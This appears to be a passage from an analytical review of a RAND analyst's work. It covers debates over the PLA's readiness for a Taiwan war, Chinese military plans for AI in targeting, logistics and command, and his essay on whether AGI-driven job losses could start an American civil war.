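Heath wrote that the PLA had made "virtually no" preparation for a war over Taiwan, and that he could find no Chinese military study of how to defeat American forces or occupy the island. He conceded that a classified plan probably existed, but doubted that it was very detailed, given the lack of open research behind it. On the podcast he said he had looked through ten or fifteen years of writings.

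His critics are more convincing here. Tirk cited a 2006 PLA textbook that sets out a joint island landing campaign, a 2013 volume on the military geography of the Taiwan Strait and a 2015 book on seizing ports. He added that the PLA now publishes less, so a lack of evidence in open sources proves little. None of these titles is quite the study of defeating America or governing Taiwan that Heath was looking for, but they are hard to reconcile with "virtually no" preparation. The same is true of the PLA's training grounds. The PLA has built a mock-up of Taiwan's presidential office at its Zhurihe base in northern China. It also has a site on Nantian Island, on the east coast, where amphibious vehicles can swim ashore, cross an obstacle course and attack a village defended by trenches.

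Heath also argued that China would have built many more dedicated landing ships if it meant to conquer Taiwan. Tirk called the claim that China isn't building the amphibious forces it needs "demonstrably untrue". He pointed to civilian vehicle ferries, special barges, commercial landing craft and large hovercraft. Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, made the same case in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (2026). He wrote that the PLA has repeatedly launched amphibious armoured vehicles straight from modified ferries, which means the ferries could join the first assault as well as bring in later supplies.

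Heath's sentence was literally correct, since he wrote only about dedicated landing ships. Tirk agrees that ferries let China avoid expanding that fleet. But Heath's source for the sentence was a US Naval War College report on China's military use of civilian shipping, so he evidently knew about the ferries. Leaving them out made China look less prepared than it is.

Shugart argues mainly against Dennis Blair, a former head of US Pacific Command who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China can't conquer Taiwan. Shugart doesn't name Heath, but in a list of sceptical views he links the point about the PLA's "political character" to a publication on RAND's website, which may well be one of Heath's.

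### Missiles near Taiwan and a longer war

Heath made his largest concession in the Lawfare article, where he wrote that the PLA "might well" win an opening clash near Taiwan, because the island lies just off China's coast and China has thousands of anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles. He held that this advantage reflects China's wealth and geography more than its soldiers' skill, since any country with the same missiles in the same place would pose the same threat. Beyond the missiles' range, the PLA would have to rely on leadership, training and joint operations, in which he thought it compared badly with the American military. The PLA also has only one overseas base, in Djibouti. He argued that wars between great powers tend to spread and last for years, and that over that time the American military's greater skill would give it an advantage.

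Shugart's figures show how large the concession is. He cited Pentagon counts of 550 intermediate-range and 1,300 medium-range ballistic missiles. Over roughly a decade, China built more than 400 hardened aircraft shelters, while the US Air Force built 22 in the region. China also has more than 130 air bases within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait. The shelters are the most revealing of these because they add little to national prestige and make sense mainly for a country that expects to come under fire and keep fighting. Heath could still call them preparedness, but they are hard to reconcile with a military that cares little about combat.

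Shugart also questioned how much American combat experience would count. US forces have fought far more than the PLA in recent decades, but the US Navy last fought a near-equal opponent at Leyte Gulf in 1944.

Since 2023 Heath had argued that neither China nor the United States could mobilise for total war, though he allowed for long, intermittent conflict. If that is right, the side that won the first fighting near Taiwan might keep what it had taken, and American superiority elsewhere would matter less in a long war than he supposes.

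Heath thinks Beijing will avoid testing its military in war. He interpreted the doubling of China's nuclear arsenal over five years as a way to deter the United States without building better conventional forces, which would require Beijing to give up political control of the army. He thinks Saddam Hussein's mistake was to face the Americans without nuclear weapons. If relations turned hostile, China could arm America's enemies and let Washington exhaust itself defending its allies. Iran, North Korea and Russia are the obvious candidates, and on the podcast he added Mexican cartels.

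Heath's conclusion that war is improbable rests at least as much on the prospect of American intervention as on the PLA's commissars and party committees. He wrote in 2025 that China's "lumbering military" could probably subdue Taiwan if it didn't also have to fight the Americans. He thinks Beijing is waiting for Washington to drop its commitment to Taiwan, and would then be much more willing to use force. In 2022 he explicitly advised the United States to keep its deterrent in place.

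### Hardware, mirror-imaging and the signs of change

On the podcast, a year before Tirk and Shugart published, Heath gave his general answer to evidence about equipment. He said that research on the PLA is dominated by people who study tanks, ships and missiles, many of them with military or intelligence backgrounds like his own. But hardware, he argued, can't show whether leaders intend to use it or whether soldiers can. When the hosts asked about China's new landing barges, he admitted that he was no expert on ships and that the barges had an obvious military use. But he thought they were slow and easy to destroy, and better suited to the later stages of an invasion or to occupying an island that had already surrendered. He took them as a sign that Beijing wants the option of force.

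His second answer was about mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a foreign organisation works like one's own. American analysts know the American military, which he considers an anomaly, and expect the PLA to resemble it. He said he had made this mistake for years. His warning is fair, but it also applies to his own comparisons of the PLA with the militaries of Iraq and the developing world, few of which have China's industry or missiles.

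Other specialists share many of Heath's doubts without adopting his explanation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall* paired his paper with a warning that China's economy and society will limit the PLA's ability to recruit the right people. Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, an assessment for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called China a formidable military challenge but judged that the PLA would probably show significant weaknesses in war. He listed corruption, joint operations and mission command (letting junior commanders decide how to reach an objective), which are close to Heath's concerns. He also listed undersea warfare and projecting power far from home, which depend at least partly on equipment and bases. A reader can accept that the PLA has all these weaknesses without accepting Heath's view that it exists mainly for politics.

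Heath has described the signs that would change his mind. A top leader would declare that China no longer enjoys a fairly safe environment, and preparing for war would replace development as the national priority. Purges of opponents, war propaganda and a diplomatic campaign to isolate the enemy would follow, as they did to some extent before China attacked Vietnam in 1979. He also suggested watching for a surge of films and novels about war with America. Inside the PLA, he would expect the party to demote commissars, restrict party committees, cut indoctrination and promote on merit, and then perhaps to test the results in a small clash with a neighbour. He warned that after the political groundwork, the danger could rise quickly and the timing of an attack would be very hard to predict.

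These tests are hard to apply to the purge of late January 2026, about three weeks after the Lawfare article, when Xi removed Zhang Youxia, the PLA's senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its joint staff. Tirk reported two explanations from outside analysts, that the generals were holding up the goals for 2027 or that they had lost a political struggle. Removing them for holding up the goals would mean that Xi cares enough about fighting ability to dismiss his most senior commanders over it, while a political struggle would fit Heath's account of an army that puts loyalty first. Tirk thought both motives possible and expected the purge to hinder the PLA's command of large joint operations either way.

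## Artificial intelligence in Heath's work, 2021 to 2026

Heath has written very little about Chinese military AI. RAND's list of his publications has no title on the subject. The closest is *Disrupting Deterrence* (2022), on how technologies affect strategic deterrence, but the list doesn't show what he contributed to it. Heath assessed the PLA's strengths and weaknesses at length in a January 2026 Lawfare article and on George Mason University's podcast, but didn't mention AI in either. Some of the RAND reports he wrote or co-wrote touch on AI as part of a larger subject. The only piece he has written mainly about AI deals with American politics.

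### AI in the RAND reports

In *China's Quest for Global Primacy* (2021), Heath and colleagues included AI in the goals that Beijing might set for its armed forces. By mid-century, the PLA would be the most technologically advanced military in the world, and its services would use AI and related technologies to fight as a single joint force. They inferred these goals from Xi's ambition to lead the world in technology and from PLA specialists' hopes of using AI to "leapfrog" the US military. They noted that the specialists disagreed about how to do it, and cited congressional testimony by Elsa Kania, an expert on Chinese military innovation. Under these goals, a technological lead would support Chinese power mainly in the Asia-Pacific, and the PLA would still be far less able than the US military to fight around the world.

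These passages are only a few sentences and some table entries. They are also part of a strategy that the authors constructed themselves, so they are weak evidence of what the PLA has decided about AI.

That same year, Heath wrote a short introduction to US-China competition on his own. In one paragraph on AI, he summarised the work of other RAND researchers without adding a view of his own. One team had warned that military AI carried ethical, operational and strategic risks. Another had judged that China had the advantage in large data sets, while the United States kept a modest lead in developing AI because it was much stronger in advanced semiconductors. The studies he reviewed ran only to mid-2020, before large language models were widely used, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest.

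*Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare* (2023) is more useful for understanding why the PLA wants AI. Cozad, Heath and other colleagues finished the research in December 2021 for the Pentagon's office of cost assessment and program evaluation. The PLA sees AI as part of how wars are now fought.

### Systems warfare and intelligentized warfare

According to Cozad and colleagues, the PLA sees modern war as a confrontation between whole operational systems, whereas earlier wars set unit against unit or ship against ship. An operational system consists of everything that has to work together in a campaign, such as sensors, communications, headquarters, weapons and supplies. One side can therefore defeat the other without destroying most of its forces. For example, a missile battery is of little use without its radar or data link, even if the missiles are intact. The PLA calls this systems warfare,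 and expects it to involve precision strikes and attacks on networks across the whole battlefield, or even globally. It reached these ideas partly through intensive study of other countries' wars since the mid-1990s.

"Intelligentized warfare" is the PLA's name for the next stage of warfare, in which AI is used throughout weapons, intelligence and command. In 2020 Xi listed three steps in modernising the PLA. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) explains them. Mechanization gives the armed forces enough modern weapons. Informatization connects those weapons and turns what they detect into digital data. Intelligentization uses AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. China's 2019 defence white paper had already referred to signs that intelligentized warfare was emerging, which Heath and his co-authors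 quoted in 2021.

A network of sensors and weapons produces more data than a staff can sort in time, and the side that sorts it faster can strike the critical parts of the other's network first. But an army that relies on AI for this also gives its enemy more to attack. Wang and colleagues reported that professors at the PLA Army Engineering University worry about strikes on computing centres and power plants.

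The PLA began talking about the third step before it had finished the second. Cozad and colleagues found that the PLA considered itself weaker than the United States, largely because it had made limited progress in informatization and in fighting as a connected system. Its self-assessments also dwelt on political reliability and mobilisation, which American assessments rarely cover. The researchers expected these doubts to make Xi more reluctant to use force. Heath later made a similar argument under his own name.

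### The PLA's plans for AI

The best guide to the PLA's more recent thinking is not Heath's work but the 2026 paper by Austin Horng-En Wang, Emily Lathrop, Michael Chase and William Marcellino. They reviewed more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in journals and newspapers connected with the PLA.

Wang and colleagues found that most of the research was about improving the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. For example, two writers from an air defence brigade described a system in which commanders would send out a live list of targets instead of assigning weapons in advance. Software would then compare the available weapons, give each target to a suitable one and coordinate the attack. Other researchers worked on drone swarms. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that the National University of Defense Technology was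 testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones.

Local units of the PLA's army, navy and air force have also reported using AI in logistics to manage warehouses, and researchers want to use it to predict when equipment will fail. Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications discussed the more ambitious aims, faster battlefield decisions and weapons that coordinate with each other, only as concepts. They found no evidence of concrete use, but cautioned that academic articles may not reflect what units do. Secrecy could also hide both successes and failures.

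Procurement records show that the PLA is at least buying AI tools. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period for tools built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, a small number on a platform with about 25,000 notices a day. PLA experts hope to use the models throughout command, communications and surveillance, partly because they run on Chinese-made chips. But military researchers reported unstable results, including a tendency to assign targets too aggressively, and noted that the tests so far had used small samples.

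PLA writers are fairly open about such problems. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed over 370 articles in the PLA's official newspaper and found that they covered malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation as well as the expected advantages. Wang and colleagues found that some PLA writers fear "information cocoons", in which officers consider only the options the software gives them. These writers also complain that the PLA lacks realistic data, especially for underwater and air combat, and that too few decision-makers understand AI.

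### AI in a political army

Heath has not published an account of how AI would affect a military built for politics. The implications below are inferences from his other work.

In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Iida (2022) writes that the PLA expects AI and human officers to share command decisions, each making up for the other's weaknesses. But software that proposes a plan in seconds saves little time if a commissar and a party committee then have to approve it. On Heath's view, AI should therefore help the PLA least with large decisions in a fast-moving campaign. It should help more in air defence or drone attacks, where the party can approve the rules beforehand and leave the rest to machines and operators.

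Heath wrote in Lawfare that advanced weapons are extremely difficult to use well without skilled troops and good supporting institutions. On George Mason University's podcast, he gave the PLA a C overall and said it deserved even that only because of its weapons and technology, especially its missiles. He also said the PLA has trouble recruiting and keeping educated young people from the cities. Drones and automation might reduce the number of troops it needs, but it would need more of those educated young people to run them.

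But there is a good argument that AI might reduce the harm coup-proofing does to an army's performance in battle. It could let a few trusted people at the centre follow events and direct units quickly, without giving local commanders more freedom. It might also make up for poor judgement lower down. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who can't assess a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make their own operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Wang and colleagues suggested watching whether the PLA will use advanced AI to address such shortcomings.

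If that worked, the party could have a more capable army without giving up political control, and the trade-off at the centre of Heath's theory would matter less. This possibility is probably the largest gap in his case against the PLA. He tells analysts to look for mostly political signs of change, such as the demotion of commissars, and none of these would reveal an improvement that came through software.

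It may not work. Wang and colleagues judged that the AI of late 2025 was still too brittle for many tactical decisions, though such judgements can go out of date quickly. The party would also have to trust the software and the people who maintain it. Yet Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", and suggested that the PLA may assume it will be, which would be a strange assumption for this army once software had a part in command.

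### Artificial general intelligence and civil war

Heath's one publication mainly about AI is *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), which is not about the PLA. In it, he asked what would happen politically if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people, took the jobs of the educated. The essay continues his earlier work on weakening states, with AI as a further source of strain.

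Heath began with the workers whom new technology usually hurts. By one estimate he cited, automation eliminated about 400,000 American jobs between 1990 and 2007, mostly among people without college degrees. Educated workers largely escaped because their skills were hard to automate, but AGI would remove that protection. Heath listed lawyers, analysts, programmers and financial workers among those at risk, and thought many could lose their jobs before AI reached the level of AGI. He expected new jobs to appear, but thought there would probably be far fewer good ones than the technology destroyed.

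To explain why this would be so dangerous, he turned to Peter Turchin, a scholar who looks for regularities in the rise and fall of states. Turchin built on the work of Jack Goldstone, a political scientist at George Mason University, where Heath took his doctorate. In their account, two conditions together tend to break states down:

- **Popular immiseration** means stagnant or falling living standards for the bottom 90 percent of earners. It lowers trust in government and makes people readier to support movements against the system.
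- **Elite overproduction** means that far more people seek elite positions than there are positions. Some of those who miss out become "counter-elites", who use popular anger to lead a challenge to the state.

The second condition matters because discontented people without elite allies usually lack the organisation and money to force change. Elites can generally contain popular anger while they stay united. Frustrated elites know how the government, the army and the economy work, and can supply what a popular movement lacks.

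Heath thought the United States already showed both conditions. Working-class incomes had stagnated or worsened since the 1970s, the gap in life expectancy between graduates and everyone else had widened, and public trust in government had rarely exceeded 20 percent since 2008. Many graduates worked in jobs that didn't require their degrees, even years after college. AGI would add many professionals who had lost income and status and had reason to oppose the leaders who had backed the technology. If they led an uprising and the state tried to suppress it, the result could be civil war or revolution.

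He considered liberal democracies especially vulnerable because they are less likely than autocracies to control ambitious elites through purges and repression. Rival factions in a democracy may use public institutions against each other, and Heath saw signs that this had already begun in some of the richest and most stable democracies.

### How far the evidence supports the forecast

Heath wrote in the essay that about 75 percent of past societies in this predicament suffered some kind of political collapse, such as civil war or revolution. He attributed the figure to Turchin and Goldstone but didn't list the cases or explain how they chose them. The selection matters because collapses are well recorded, while a society that had too many ambitious people and falling living standards but got through it may attract little notice. If the sample contains mainly societies that were already in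 crisis, the figure shows how crises tend to end, but not how often inequality and frustrated elites lead to one.

Most of recorded history also concerns agrarian states that had no elections, welfare systems or professional police. Elections give frustrated elites a way to take power without an army, although Heath is right that this doesn't always keep them peaceful. If American workers have been losing ground since the 1970s, as Heath's evidence suggests, the country has lived with at least one of the two conditions for about fifty years without a civil war. The 75 percent figure is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it isn't the probability of civil war in the United States.

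Heath's evidence on jobs is also weaker than it looks. He cited a Pew study in which one in five American jobs had "high exposure" to AI, with graduates and high earners the most exposed. A job can count as exposed whether AI will replace the worker or help them. He also wrote that, according to Goldman Sachs, AGI could wipe out 300 million jobs worldwide. The bank's 2023 estimate was about generative AI and counted work exposed to automation, much of which it expected AI to assist.

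None of this makes mass displacement unlikely. AI has become much better at professional work since Heath wrote, and a system that matched people across most intellectual tasks would threaten far more jobs than either estimate was designed to measure. But the political effects would depend on how the jobs were lost. Sudden layoffs would create a large group of experienced, well-connected people with a shared grievance. If employers hired fewer graduates instead, the losses would fall on young people with less money and influence, and pressure would build more slowly, giving governments more time to respond. This second case is closer to what Turchin means by elite overproduction.

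### Remedies and "alignment"

Heath discussed three remedies and had little confidence in any of them. The first was to guarantee most people food, housing, health care and basic education, which would leave counter-elites with fewer followers. He thought this would be extremely expensive and that the rich would block the taxes to pay for it, as they usually have. He cited the historian Walter Scheidel, who found that only pandemics, wars, communist revolutions and state collapse have overcome high inequality.

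This is too pessimistic in the case he describes. AGI that could do most professional work would presumably make the economy far more productive. Heath wrote of its promise of "super productivity", but he didn't consider whether the added output could pay for the guarantee. Many people who now oppose higher taxes would also have lost their incomes and might want the help. The harder problem would be taxing the small group that owned the technology.

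His second remedy was to limit the number of people who seek elite positions. China has tried this by restricting access to colleges and even high schools and pushing more young people into trades and service work. Many parents fiercely resisted, and Heath thought free societies would tolerate such limits even less. The third was for the state to support surplus elites, for example by employing them. He objected that this would be expensive, would encourage still more people to seek elite status, and could give people a reason to fight for control of the state. The last objection is the strongest, because it means the remedy could make the conflict he fears more likely.

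Heath ended with "alignment", AI researchers' term for the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. He argued that the debate about alignment is important but neglects the more urgent question of whose interests within a society AI serves. The distinction is useful because an AI system could do exactly what its owners wanted and still ruin the people whose work it took over. But he gave no real argument that this question is more urgent, and a society that solved it would still be in danger if its AI systems didn't do what people intended.

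He also wrote that AGI would differ from earlier technologies only in who gained and who lost. This seems inconsistent with his description of AGI as a technology that could match people at most intellectual work. Workers displaced by earlier machines could often move into jobs that machines couldn't do, but AGI of that kind would leave far fewer such jobs.
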